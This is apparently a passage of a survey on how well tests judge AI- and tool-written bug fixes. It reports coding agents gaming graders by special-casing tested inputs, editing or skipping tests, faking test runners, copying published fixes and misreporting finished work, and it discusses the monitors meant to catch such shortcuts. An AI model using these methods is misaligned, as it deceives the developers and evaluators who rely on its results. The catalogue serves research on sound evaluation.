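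Learned predictors estimate a patch's correctness from the code, without needing an existing fix for the same fault. *Predicting Patch Correctness Based on the Similarity of Failing Test Cases* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a predictor based on the assumption that similar failing tests call for similar repairs. It finds past tests that resemble the failing one, averages the fixes developers made for them, and accepts a new patch if it is close enough to that average. When evaluated, the predictor had a 0.557 to 0.718 chance of ranking a correct patch above a wrong one, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

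ComPass, by Zhang and colleagues, trains a language model to treat versions of code as equivalent when they differ only in ways that do not affect behaviour, such as variable names or the kind of loop. It then trains the model further on patches already labelled correct or overfitting. The model classified 2,274 patches from Defects4J with 88.35% accuracy. Nafis cautions that ComPass's training data contain Defects4J fixes, and that the measured accuracy of such classifiers changes with the projects and tools in the evaluation.

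Human review can establish that a patch is correct even if it looks nothing like the developers' fix. In Nafis's procedure, two people separately read the faulty code, the fix and the candidate. They accept the candidate only if it behaves like the fix on every input that can reach the code. This rule rejects some valid repairs that behave differently from the fix. The two reviewers judged 104 groups of identical patches and agreed on all of them. Sixty of the groups had earlier verdicts and served as a check.

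### Comparing tools when some patches are unchecked

Researchers rarely check every patch by any of these methods, so published comparisons between tools often depend on guesses about the unchecked patches. Nafis proposes calculating whether those guesses could change which tool ranks first.

Suppose tools A and B each choose one patch for each of four faults. On one fault, A's patch matches the developers' fix and B's fails a test. On another, both tools choose the same patch, so it cannot separate them. On a third, A's patch passes the tests but nobody has reviewed it, while B's fails. On the last, B has the unreviewed patch and A's fails. Write $a$ and $b$ for the two unreviewed patches, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The difference in success rate is

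$$A-B=\frac{1+a-b}{4}$$

This can be from 0 to 50 percentage points, and Nafis calls the comparison open because zero is possible. If a new test shows that $b$ is wrong, the range narrows to 25 to 50 points, which decides the comparison in A's favour. If it shows that $a$ is wrong, the range narrows to 0 to 25 points and the comparison stays open.

Without the fault that A clearly won, the difference becomes $(a-b)/3$. No amount of testing can decide this comparison, because a test can only show that a patch is wrong, and if both patches are wrong the tools tie. Deciding it would require establishing that one of the patches is correct. Nafis proves the general result that tests alone cannot separate two tools that would tie if every unchecked patch were wrong.

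Using the 55,466 Defects4J patches, Nafis compared one patch-selection method with 16 alternatives. Only 3.9% of the patches lacked a label, yet four comparisons were undecided, including those with the closest rivals. Researchers usually count unlabelled patches as wrong. Doing so would have shown the method beating three of the four alternatives by 1.0 to 3.1 points before the evidence supported that result. Later evidence confirmed all three wins.

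The fourth comparison would have been a tie if every unchecked patch were wrong. Test campaigns that took 34.7 hours of computing could not settle it, but a 0.8-hour rerun did. The rerun tested patches that copied the developers' fix but that the archive had recorded as failing. Nafis then published predictions for eight other comparisons before a new round of testing, and all eight were correct.

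The copies also exposed errors in the stored test results. An exact copy of a correct fix should pass, but on the same set of faults the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, against 2.5% for the model RepairLLaMA. When rerun, 71 of these failures gave a clear result, and 68 of those passed. Ranking the two models from the archive would therefore have underrated GPT-4.

Nafis's argument also applies to leaderboards such as SWE-bench, which count a patch as a success if it fails no tests. If the recorded failures are right, the score is an upper bound on the share of patches that are correct, and adding valid tests can lower it but not raise it.

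### Replies from the defenders of tests

Defenders of tests point out that the more reliable checks need a reference patch, which everyday repairs don't have because no fix has been written yet. This limits matching and reference-based test generation mostly to benchmarks, where comparing behaviour is now used for grading. Even with a reference, Ye and colleagues' method rejected six correct patches, three of them because of imperfections or optimisations in the developers' patch.

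For everyday repairs, the remaining ways to judge a patch are predictors, which are unproven on unfamiliar projects, and human reviewers, who disagree. Three repair tools produced the same patch for a fault in a Java charting library. The researchers behind one tool called it correct, those behind another called it overfitting, and those behind the third could not tell. A panel of independent experts also called it overfitting. Ye and colleagues discussed the patch by email with the researchers behind two of the tools, who eventually agreed that it was correct. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), a single analyst, one of the paper's authors, judged each patch.

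These replies show that the alternatives are resource-intensive and imperfect, but they don't make a passing test stronger evidence. A maintainer with no reference patch is less certain than a benchmark builder who has one, and has more reason to read the code.

Defenders also argue that a wrong patch can be useful if people treat it as a diagnosis. Of Kali's 24 plausible but wrong results, 13 changed the same line as the developers' fix. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) says Kali is "clearly not" a repair technique but recommends it for finding weak test suites. In *E-APR*, Aleti and Martinez (2020) explain that when deleting code makes every test pass, the suite probably does not specify what that code was for.

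If the leap-year suite contained only the test for 2000, a tool that deletes code could pass it by removing the century rule, which would produce Patch C. Merging that patch would make the code wrongly treat 1900 as a leap year. A maintainer who used the patch only as a diagnosis would learn that the fault lies in the century rule and that no test protects that rule, and could then write a test for 1900 before attempting a repair.

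## The case that tests used as a target will be gamed

GenProg got past its tests by blind search. A language model can read a test and work out both what its author wanted and the least the model must do to pass. This worries many people who train and evaluate coding models. They hold that a test can separate good patches from bad ones only until someone selects or trains an agent to pass it. The general idea, that a measure loses its value when it becomes a target, is called Goodhart's law.

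### From measure to target

Most tests in repair benchmarks were written by someone who already had the fix. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, points out that such a test usually guards against the return of one fault and was not designed to reject wrong patches. In the paper's audit, a plausible wrong patch earned full reward on nearly a third of the training tasks. These gaps do limited harm as long as everyone who submits a patch is trying to fix the fault.

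Suppose a model trying to fix the leap-year fault writes Patch A 10% of the time, Patch B, which passes the tests but is wrong, 1% of the time, and failing patches otherwise. A training run keeps the attempts that pass and trains the model to produce more like them. About 91% of the kept attempts are A and 9% are B. The model improves a great deal, and a pass is still as good evidence as before, because one passing patch in eleven was already wrong before training.

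If the model also trains on another task that is too hard for it, but whose visible test it can special-case, every passing attempt at that task will be a special case, and special-casing is all the model will learn from it. Special-casing works wherever an agent can find out what the tests check, whereas knowing the calendar helps with only one fault. If the habit carries over to the leap-year fault, B's share rises there too, and passing the leap-year tests becomes weaker evidence of a correct patch even though those tests haven't changed.

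### The Qwen team's argument

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, makes the general argument that any automatic check measures a stand-in for the user's intent. Users never fully write down what they want from a patch, and often they can't say what is missing until they see a bad one. Training then widens the gap between the check and the intent, because it rewards the model for exploiting that gap as well as for doing the work.

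The team wants a reward to be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable reward takes little enough compute to run on every attempt in a training run. A faithful reward reflects what the user wants, not some narrow part of it. A robust reward stays accurate on unusual or adversarial patches and as the model writing the patches gets stronger. The team judges that each common way of checking code lacks one of these properties.

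| Way of checking | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of intent | Relatively |
| A language model as judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit it |
| Review by human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checks.

### How much of the argument is empirical

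Training strengthens whatever cheating succeeds during training, a point Rogero (2026) calls "almost tautologically true" in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This doesn't show how often cheating succeeds.

Other parts of the case claim more than the reasoning supports. The Qwen team calls reward hacking inevitable and cites Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can decide every question about what programs do. But a grader doesn't need a general procedure. A test could check the leap-year function against a published calendar for every year from 1601 to 2600. It would take well under a second and catch every wrong answer in that range, provided the code's author can't alter the grader. For this small job, a fixed check is scalable, faithful and robust. The claim that no fixed reward can be all three is a generalisation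 about larger software, where nobody can list the right answers in advance, and it needs evidence.

The paper's best evidence is a training experiment. The team trained a Qwen-Turbo model on repair tasks, with and without a monitor, using test results as the reward. The monitor checked the record of each attempt, including its commands, network requests and edited files, and cut the reward when it detected a shortcut such as looking up the original pull request. The team then ran both models on three benchmarks and counted how many passing attempts the monitor flagged. An ordinary leaderboard score would include both flagged and unflagged passes.

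| Benchmark | No monitor: all passes | No monitor: unflagged passes | Monitor: all passes | Monitor: unflagged passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

The model trained without the monitor had better test results on all three benchmarks, but it solved far fewer tasks without a flagged shortcut. Late in its training, this number fell sharply, while its overall pass rate could stay high. We would expect the two measures to diverge in this way if tests used as a target are gamed.

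A flagged pass may still be a correct fix that the agent copied. The experiment therefore shows that tests became a worse measure of unaided ability, but it shows much less about whether they let more wrong code through. The team also used the same monitor to penalize shortcuts during training and to count them at the end, so the count would miss any shortcut the monitor couldn't detect. The team kept updating the monitor during training and compared it only with no monitor, so the experiment can't show that a fixed monitor would have failed.

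The team also compared the pass rates of attempts that used different shortcuts, after closing some known leaks. Attempts that fetched an existing fix passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the grading setup passed 41.5% of the time. All the correlations were weak. Agents may tamper mostly when they are stuck on a hard task and would have failed more often anyway, so the lower pass rate doesn't show that tampering is ineffective.

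Model judges did worse than the table of properties suggests. When the team trained models to write web pages and had a judge score the code and screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer code because length raised the score. This supports the claim that judges are easy to exploit. The team also tested judges on whole software projects, where each judge had to pick the best of up to four candidates. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the right one for 70.4% of tasks, so calling such judges faithful is generous. The team used each project's own test suite to decide which candidate was best, even though the argument is that test suites are a weak measure. The team tried four kinds of reward, but not expert review.

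### Sound tests and a missing library

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) examined tests without leaks or weak assertions, the flaws that a defender of tests might blame for gaming. They gave GitHub's Copilot coding agent a working data table written in the web framework React and asked it to rebuild the table as a library of reusable parts in Angular, another framework. The React version was the specification, so the intended behaviour was unambiguous. They wrote 222 tests that operate the finished table in a browser. A library runs only when a program calls it, so the tests ran on a small demo application that was supposed to call the library.

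Two versions of the agent, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and one using GPT-5.5, each did the task nine times. In three of its runs, each version had no access to the tests. In another three, it could run them and was told they were a development aid, not the goal. In the last three, it could run them but didn't get that warning. An agent with access saw each test's name and whether it passed, but never the test's code. Every run had the same written requirement to build reusable parts instead of one large demo.

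Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo used the library for four features (selecting rows, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation) or had its own copy of them.

| Agent | Access to the tests | Scores out of 222 | Runs where the demo bypassed the library for at least one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude | With warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
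| Claude | Without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT | With warning | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT | Without warning | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

The run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. Every other run with access scored nearly perfectly, and the score did not show whether the library worked. To confirm their reading of the code, Ma and colleagues replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. Disabling the library's resizing code in one GPT run left all 29 resizing tests passing, while doing the same in a Claude run with the same overall score made 12 of the 29 fail. Another GPT run had produced no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, yet its closing message described the parts as standalone.

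Suppose someone asks an agent to fix `is_leap` in a date library, and the agent instead writes the correct rule into the sample script that the tests run. Every test passes, but the library still gives the wrong answer for the year 2000.

Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because a correct library would pass all the tests. It is still gaming if gaming means passing without doing the work that a pass stands for. The study covers one task and two products with three runs per condition, which is too little to show how common the behaviour is. The behaviour is also not inevitable when tests are the target, since Claude with the warning delivered a working library and got full marks in all three runs. Access to the tests also helped, as every agent that used them beat every agent that had none. The narrow problem was that no test checked whether the demo called the library, and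 in seven of the twelve runs with access, at least part of the library was missing or unused.

Smaller omissions followed the same pattern. None of Claude's six runs with the tests shipped test files of its own, while each run without them shipped 10 or 11.

### A catalogue of methods

Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task is implemented, whether or not it breaks a stated rule. NIST explains that a measurement goes wrong when a solution departs from the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. This definition is useful for a catalogue because a patch rarely shows why its author wrote it.

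CAISI separates gaming the grader from getting hold of the solution. The first category is broad, so this section divides it by whether the agent changes the code, the tests, or the system that runs the tests. The leap-year fault can illustrate each method.

| Method | Leap-year version | Is the function right afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing a tested input | Patch B, which singles out 2000 | No |
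| Memorising expected outputs | A stored list of the tested years with their answers | No |
| Silencing the symptom | Removing a warning that appears when someone enters 29 February 2000 | No |
| Deleting, skipping or loosening a test | Patch C, with the test for 1900 taken out | No |
| Rewriting an expected value | The faulty original, with the test for 2000 changed to expect `False` | No |
| Altering the results | The faulty original, with a report that says "passed" whatever happens | No |
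| Finding the hidden tests | Special cases for every hidden year | Usually not |
| Finding the published fix | Patch A, copied from the project's website | Yes |

### Changing the code to fit the tests

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) provides many of the best-documented patches. A model wrote some of them after Rajan told it to pass the tests without solving the issue, so they show what the tests permit. Others come from published training data, where agents were trying to do the task and the tests accepted the result. Rajan ran both kinds to confirm that they behave differently from the reference patch. For the training data, language models then judged which differences were real errors, and no person checked those labels.

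Special-casing can be cruder than in Patch B. One of the deliberate patches, for the astronomy library Astropy, checks whether either of two particular tests is running and changes its behaviour only then. Another, for Django, sets up a secure database connection only if the certificate file has the name used in the test. The training data contains an unprompted example, a patch that makes an exception for the exact location in a data structure that the test examines. A reviewer can often spot such code because it mentions a name or value that the program shouldn't depend on.

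A patch can also pass tests by memorising the expected outputs. In Rajan's attack on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired edition of SWE-Bench Pro, one patch that was supposed to rewrite search queries by a general rule instead contained a table of the 16 tested queries and their answers. Random inputs often don't prevent this, because tests usually fix the seed, the starting number that makes a random sequence repeatable. An agent in the training data wrote a patch that recognised the tests' seeds and looked up the answers. Adding more tests doesn't help if the agent can read them, because it can add their answers to the table.

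Silencing the symptom means removing the sign of a fault without fixing the fault. CAISI describes a task in which a check inside the program failed because two sets of entries overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check instead, and the tests passed.

The same method can remove an error that users need. In SymPy, creating a point in a certain way produced the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" even for ordinary coordinates. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) shows that the reference patch still raises the error for a point that has an imaginary coordinate, but a plausible patch from an agent called CodeStory does not. In Rajan's training data, one patch to a login service dropped its checks for an encrypted connection and for an acceptable signature method. Tests that only confirm that a valid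 login succeeds can't detect the missing checks.

An agent can also leave out whatever the tests don't check. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a task that asked for a cache, a store of recent results, but whose tests covered only the cache's error handling. A cache that saved nothing and never found anything passed every test, and the team discarded the task.

It is often impossible to tell such a patch from an honest failure. One agent in Rajan's training data changed a registry so that it loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have. That may be an attempt to do just enough, or an ordinary bug. The tests rewarded the change either way, and the reward is what matters in a training run.

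### Changing the tests

An agent that can edit the tests used to grade it can pass them without changing the program. It can delete a test, mark it to be skipped, weaken its assertion or change the expected value. For example, removing the assertion from the test for 2000 leaves a test that checks nothing, like `test_runs`. In some projects, tests compare the program's output with a stored copy, and the agent can replace that copy with the wrong output.

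CAISI found that agents working on SWE-bench Verified changed expected outputs, suppressed warnings and errors, and skipped failing tests. None of this helped them, because the grader restores the original test files before running them. A maintainer who runs the tests as the agent submitted them doesn't have this protection.

A correct patch sometimes has to edit a test. If an old test required `is_leap(2000)` to be false, for example, the patch would have to change it. An edit is suspicious when it makes a test accept more than the bug report justifies. The Qwen team's catalogue blurs this distinction. Its example of tampering with tests is an agent on a Django task that was told it didn't have to modify any tests and created a separate new test file to reproduce the fault. Django's own guidelines ask human contributors for a test of the fault. The team is reasonably concerned that a leftover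 file might affect the grading, but counting the file as tampering would penalize good practice.

### Changing how results come about

An agent may also leave the program and tests unchanged and interfere with how the tests are run or reported. It can change which tests run, their time limits, how often they repeat, or which package versions they use. It can also replace the test runner or alter its report. Such changes can turn every failure into a pass at once, regardless of the bug or programming language. In a review, they appear as edits to configuration or support files that the bug report gives no reason to change.

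Dan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on the original SWE-Bench Pro grader, which ran in the environment the agent had just used. The grader restored the test files but not the programs that run them. A scripted agent received full marks by replacing one of those programs with a fake, without changing any source code.

With the network closed, some real agents couldn't download a package their solution needed, so they did something subtler and built an imitation of it on the machine, outside the patch. Agents using Gemini, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling did this. The tests passed where the agent had worked but failed on a clean copy of the project. The imitation may have begun as a way to keep working without the package, but the pass was still false because nobody who merged the patch would have had the imitation.

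### Finding the answer

Looking up the solution is a separate category because the resulting patch is often correct. Agents have found fixes on the project's website, in newer releases of the package, and in version histories that include later changes. CAISI saw OpenAI's o3 read the current version of a function whose old version it was supposed to repair. The Qwen team describes an agent that worked out which pull request had solved its task and requested the changes directly.

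It hardly matters to a maintainer that Patch A was copied from the calendar project, because the resulting leap-year function is correct. A developer who finds that another branch of the project has already fixed a fault should use that fix. In a benchmark, however, a correct but copied patch can make the model look more capable than it is, since the model may be unable to fix a fault that nobody has fixed before. In training, rewarding such a patch teaches the model to search for existing fixes instead of debugging.

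One of Dan and colleagues' checks gives an idea of how much copying can inflate a score. A frontier model had copied the published solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved in SWE-Bench Pro. With access to GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. So the model could apparently solve about two thirds of these tasks without copying, and copying accounted for the other 114 passes. Some of the 114 may have failed by chance on the second run, since an agent doesn't solve the same tasks on every attempt. But in a similar experiment that Dan and colleagues cite, blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes, which suggests that chance plays a small part.

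A model can also remember a fix from its training data, in which case there is no search to detect. Rajan asked a model for wrong patches without showing it the reference patches. Of the 91 patches that passed, 28 matched the reference patch except for formatting. The model may have remembered them, but many of these fixes are short, and the shortest way to pass may be the correct fix.

An agent that finds the hidden tests, unlike one that finds the fix, still has to write the code, but it can special-case the inputs those tests use. The tests then lose the advantage of being held out, and the patch may well be wrong. Rogero cites a report by METR that GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions on one task to reveal the hidden tests.

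### When the grader fails without help

A grader can also pass an incorrect patch when no agent has tried to mislead it. Training rewards these passes too, so an agent can learn to rely on a flaw in the grader that it didn't create.

If the leap-year test file crashes while loading, no tests run, so a grader that looks only for failures will report success. SWE-bench counts a missing test as a failure, but it still has to read the test log correctly. *UTBoost* (2025) found that the program reading the log had missed many tests, including 55 in a single Django task. As a result, the lists of required tests were wrong for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Correcting the lists revealed that 79 patches previously counted as passes were wrong. Dan and colleagues found a similar fault in a log reader for JavaScript tests, which had dropped failures on 47 tasks.

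Rajan's audit had such failures too. A filter meant to discard faulty new tests let through those that it had skipped or that had crashed. A separate script applied only the parts of a patch that fitted the code, dropped the rest without a warning and ran the tests on the result, so the verdict did not show that part of the patch was missing.

Tests that come with a patch may have nothing to do with the fault. A project that wants tests with every patch might check automatically whether the patch changes a test file. The assertion-free `test_runs` would pass that check, and so would correcting a spelling mistake in a comment in that file. People who build training tasks have a related problem when they use whatever tests came with a pull request. The Qwen team gives an example from PlasmaPy, a physics library that failed to load if an optional package was missing. The tests attached to that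 task check physics calculations, so fixing the loading fault doesn't change their results.

It helps to require a test that fails before the reference patch and passes after it, but a pull request often contains more than one change. Rajan found two training tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work in the same pull request. A patch that ignored the reported issue received full reward.

Some training runs use a language model as the grader because no suitable tests exist, but these judges can approve wrong code. The Qwen team found that, on large projects, its judges often read the code without running it and accepted whatever looked plausible. When they wrote tests, the tests tended to check single functions, so a project that could not start might still score well. Some judges fixed bugs in the submitted code before scoring it. Others dismissed a failing test by arguing that the program's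 behaviour was acceptable. With better instructions, the judge picked the best candidate on 67.4% of tasks, up from 57.9%, but a still longer list of rules lowered this to 59.6%.

Judging a test is no easier for a model than judging a patch. Rajan had one model write new tests to catch known wrong patches, and another decide whether each test would catch them. Of the 61 approvals that could be checked by running the tests, 30 were wrong. Some of the approved tests failed on the correct patch, and others passed on both the correct and the wrong patch. In the run with the cleanest comparison, the judge reported that seven weak tasks had been repaired, but only one had been.

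Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found 219 separate flaws in ten agent benchmarks and sorted them into eight classes. Some classes involve poor isolation, where the agent shares an environment with the grader, has more permissions than it needs, or can read the answers. In others, the grader runs code that the agent supplied, accepts output that the agent could have altered, or uses a model judge that follows instructions hidden in the submission. The remaining two are loose text matching and gaps in the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues note that a flaw may be harmless alone but serious in combination with others. For example, internet access does little damage unless the answers are also online, where the agent can look them up.

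## How often tests accept wrong patches and reject right ones

A test suite can accept a wrong patch, which inflates a benchmark score, or reject a correct one, which lowers it. Researchers have measured both errors on the same few benchmarks and published rates from about 1% to about 60%. Much of that spread exists because they counted different things. For example, the two leap-year tests accept Patch B, so a researcher counting tasks with weak tests would include this one, but a researcher counting wrong patches among those that passed might find none if nobody submitted B.

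### Wrong patches written on purpose

Rajan's deliberate attacks covered 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacking model read the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and wrote up to three patches per task. Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference on 6 to 12 inputs chosen by another model, and counted it only if the results differed.

| Attacking model | Tasks that accepted a patch unlike the reference | Tasks where the difference appeared on an input the issue states |
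|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference patch (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so these rates depend on the attacker as much as on the tests. An agent in a training run doesn't have the reference patch, so 32.0% is a better guide than 57.8% to how often a model like Sonnet 5.5 could get a wrong patch past the tests there. The last column is the stricter measure, because an issue often leaves open what should happen on other inputs, and a patch that differs from the reference there may be a valid alternative. All 49 tasks come from Astropy and Django, two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

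Tests that can be fooled don't necessarily raise anyone's score. Rajan found that 134 public submissions had a pass rate 28.6 points higher on tasks whose tests Sonnet 5.5 had fooled than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of that gap arises because Sonnet 5.5 could fool a task's tests only if it could get some patch to pass, and tasks that are easy for it to pass are also easy for the public submissions. Allowing for this left a modest effect, which was clear only after Rajan pooled three runs of the attack.

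### Wrong patches from agents doing the task

The first training set Rajan audited came from SWE-smith, whose developers had released 5,016 records of agents' attempts and used them to train an open model. They kept an attempt only if its patch passed the task's tests. Rajan excluded patches identical to the reference fix, took one attempt per task from 12 projects, and compared 873 patches with the reference by running both.

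Of these 873 patches, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 then read the issue, both patches and the results for each of the 169. It judged 60 patches wrong (6.9% of the 873). In 91 cases it found only harmless differences, such as a different order or format, and it could not decide on the other 18. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

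Rajan established the 19.4% difference rate by running code, but the 6.9% error rate depends on a model's reading of the issue. A second model that had not seen the first verdicts agreed that 56 of the 60 patches were wrong and called 32 more wrong. The error rate is therefore 6.4% if both must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. Models from one family chose the inputs and made all the judgements, so they may share blind spots.

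Two other public training sets had lower rates, 5.4% in R2E-Gym and 2.3% in a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. One wrong patch in R2E-Gym sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website even when the user had switched that behaviour off.

These low rates are compatible with the 57.8% success rate for deliberate attacks. An attack succeeds if a task's tests accept a single wrong patch from a model trying to write one, whereas most agents trying to fix a fault don't write wrong patches that pass. Agents could get far more wrong patches past the tests than they do now.

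### When a difference counts as a fault

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, audited passing patches from frontier models one at a time:

1. An agent sets up three copies of the project, one with the model's patch, one with the reference patch and one with neither.
2. It splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover.
3. It searches the patch for likely faults, such as hard-coded answers or code that no test runs.
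4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that fails on the model's patch and passes on the reference.
5. A second agent decides from the task description, without using the reference, whether the test checks something the task requires. One valid failing test refutes the patch.

| Benchmark | Passing patches | Refuted | Share refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
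| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| Total | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

The total depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied nearly two thirds of the patches and four fifths of the refutations. Its developers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch instead of taking them from pull requests.

Some of the refuted patches are plainly wrong. The tests for one DeepSWE task checked only that one compressed file was shorter than another, and a patch passed by cutting off the end of the file, which corrupted it. In a more debatable case, the task was to let users assign values to an array in steps, including backwards. The patch did this correctly unless the user assigned an array to its own reverse, in which case it overwrote values it still needed. The task description doesn't mention this case.

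Rajan also checked 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from five leading models. Of these, 542 (40%) gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement the task states, close to the share that Yao and colleagues refuted. But two model screens and a stricter model review confirmed only 12 of the 542 as wrong, or 0.9% of all the patches, which Rajan calls a lower bound. The two studies used different sets of models and slightly different sets of tasks. Still, they seem to disagree less about how often patches differ from the reference than about when a difference is a fault, which both left to language models to decide.

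TestJack's verdicts are sensitive to how the audit is done. A reduced version audits a few patches per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others, without checking again whether each failure matters. On three benchmarks, it refuted 1,863 patches, compared with 1,265 for the full audit. The full audit had refuted only about half of those 1,863. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions.

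The same problem affects estimates for SWE-bench Verified. Yao and colleagues refuted 7.6% of the passing patches they generated with GPT-5.6 Sol. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthened the benchmark's tests, estimates that about one in five passing patches are wrong. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an audit overturned 26.8% of passing patches because their behavior differed from the reference patch's. This highest rate comes from the strictest standard, which can reject correct patches where the issue allows more than one behavior. *SWE-ABS* also takes its expected results from the reference patch, and Yao and colleagues warn that its tests can reject patches for such differences, for example by requiring an exact error message. But this can't explain all of its rejections, since in a sample of 100 patches that only the stronger tests rejected, *SWE-ABS* classed 46 as logic errors and 29 as incomplete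 fixes.

All these rates are well below those for GenProg and its contemporaries.

### What maintainers reject

In a study METR published in March 2026, four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from four Claude models and GPT-5; the newest of the five was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written it, although they may sometimes have been able to tell from the style.

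Maintainers disagree with one another and with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 reference patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided every merge rate by this baseline, so if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, METR reports 50%. The models' merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their SWE-bench scores after this adjustment, and 34.9 points lower before it. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests.

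The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The most serious was that the patch didn't resolve the issue or had bugs. Others were that it broke other code or that its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor but also had more passing patches rejected for not working. Much of the next model's improvement came from patches that now worked but were badly written. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Claude models.

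METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests because nobody had asked the agents to write any. This helped the agents, since a project with a rule like Django's would have sent many of those patches back. The maintainers also couldn't run the project's automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed a test-based grader.

A patch that a maintainer rejects isn't necessarily incorrect. Patch A gives the right answer for every year, but a maintainer might refuse it because Python's standard library already has a leap-year function that the project could call. *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) built 303 repair tasks around requirements that reviewers had raised on real pull requests, with separate tests for the fault and for the requirement. Of 644 patches that fixed the fault, 221 did not meet the requirement. The reference patches that METR's maintainers rejected can't all have been wrong, since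 other maintainers had merged them and the projects kept using them.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the reference patches met this standard, but the models' scores still fell by roughly half, so objections to finishing touches don't explain the whole gap. The gap ranged from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, and METR found only weak evidence that it was growing over time.

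The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. Newer models may do better. The study is good evidence that test results overstate how ready patches are to merge, but it gives only a loose upper limit on how many passing patches were wrong.

### Correct patches that fail

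Suppose the calendar project's developers had put the 400-year rule in a helper function called `is_leap_century`, and their test file imported that function by name. Patch A has no function with that name, so the test file would crash on loading and the grader would reject a correct patch, even though the bug report never mentioned a helper.

The same thing happened in SWE-bench Verified. A user of Pylint, a code checker for Python, asked for its diagrams to show type annotations. The developers added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import but the issue doesn't mention. In another task, the issue describes one fault in a SymPy function, but the developers fixed three in the same pull request, and the tests check all three.

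OpenAI found these examples in its February 2026 audit. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required one specific implementation, and in 18.8%, they checked for features the issue didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other problems.

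The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with. Those 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, not counting any among the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't review. That is still more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%.

OpenAI estimated in a July 2026 report that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). In one task, the description specifies a single space at the start of a line in a table of contents, but the hidden test requires two.

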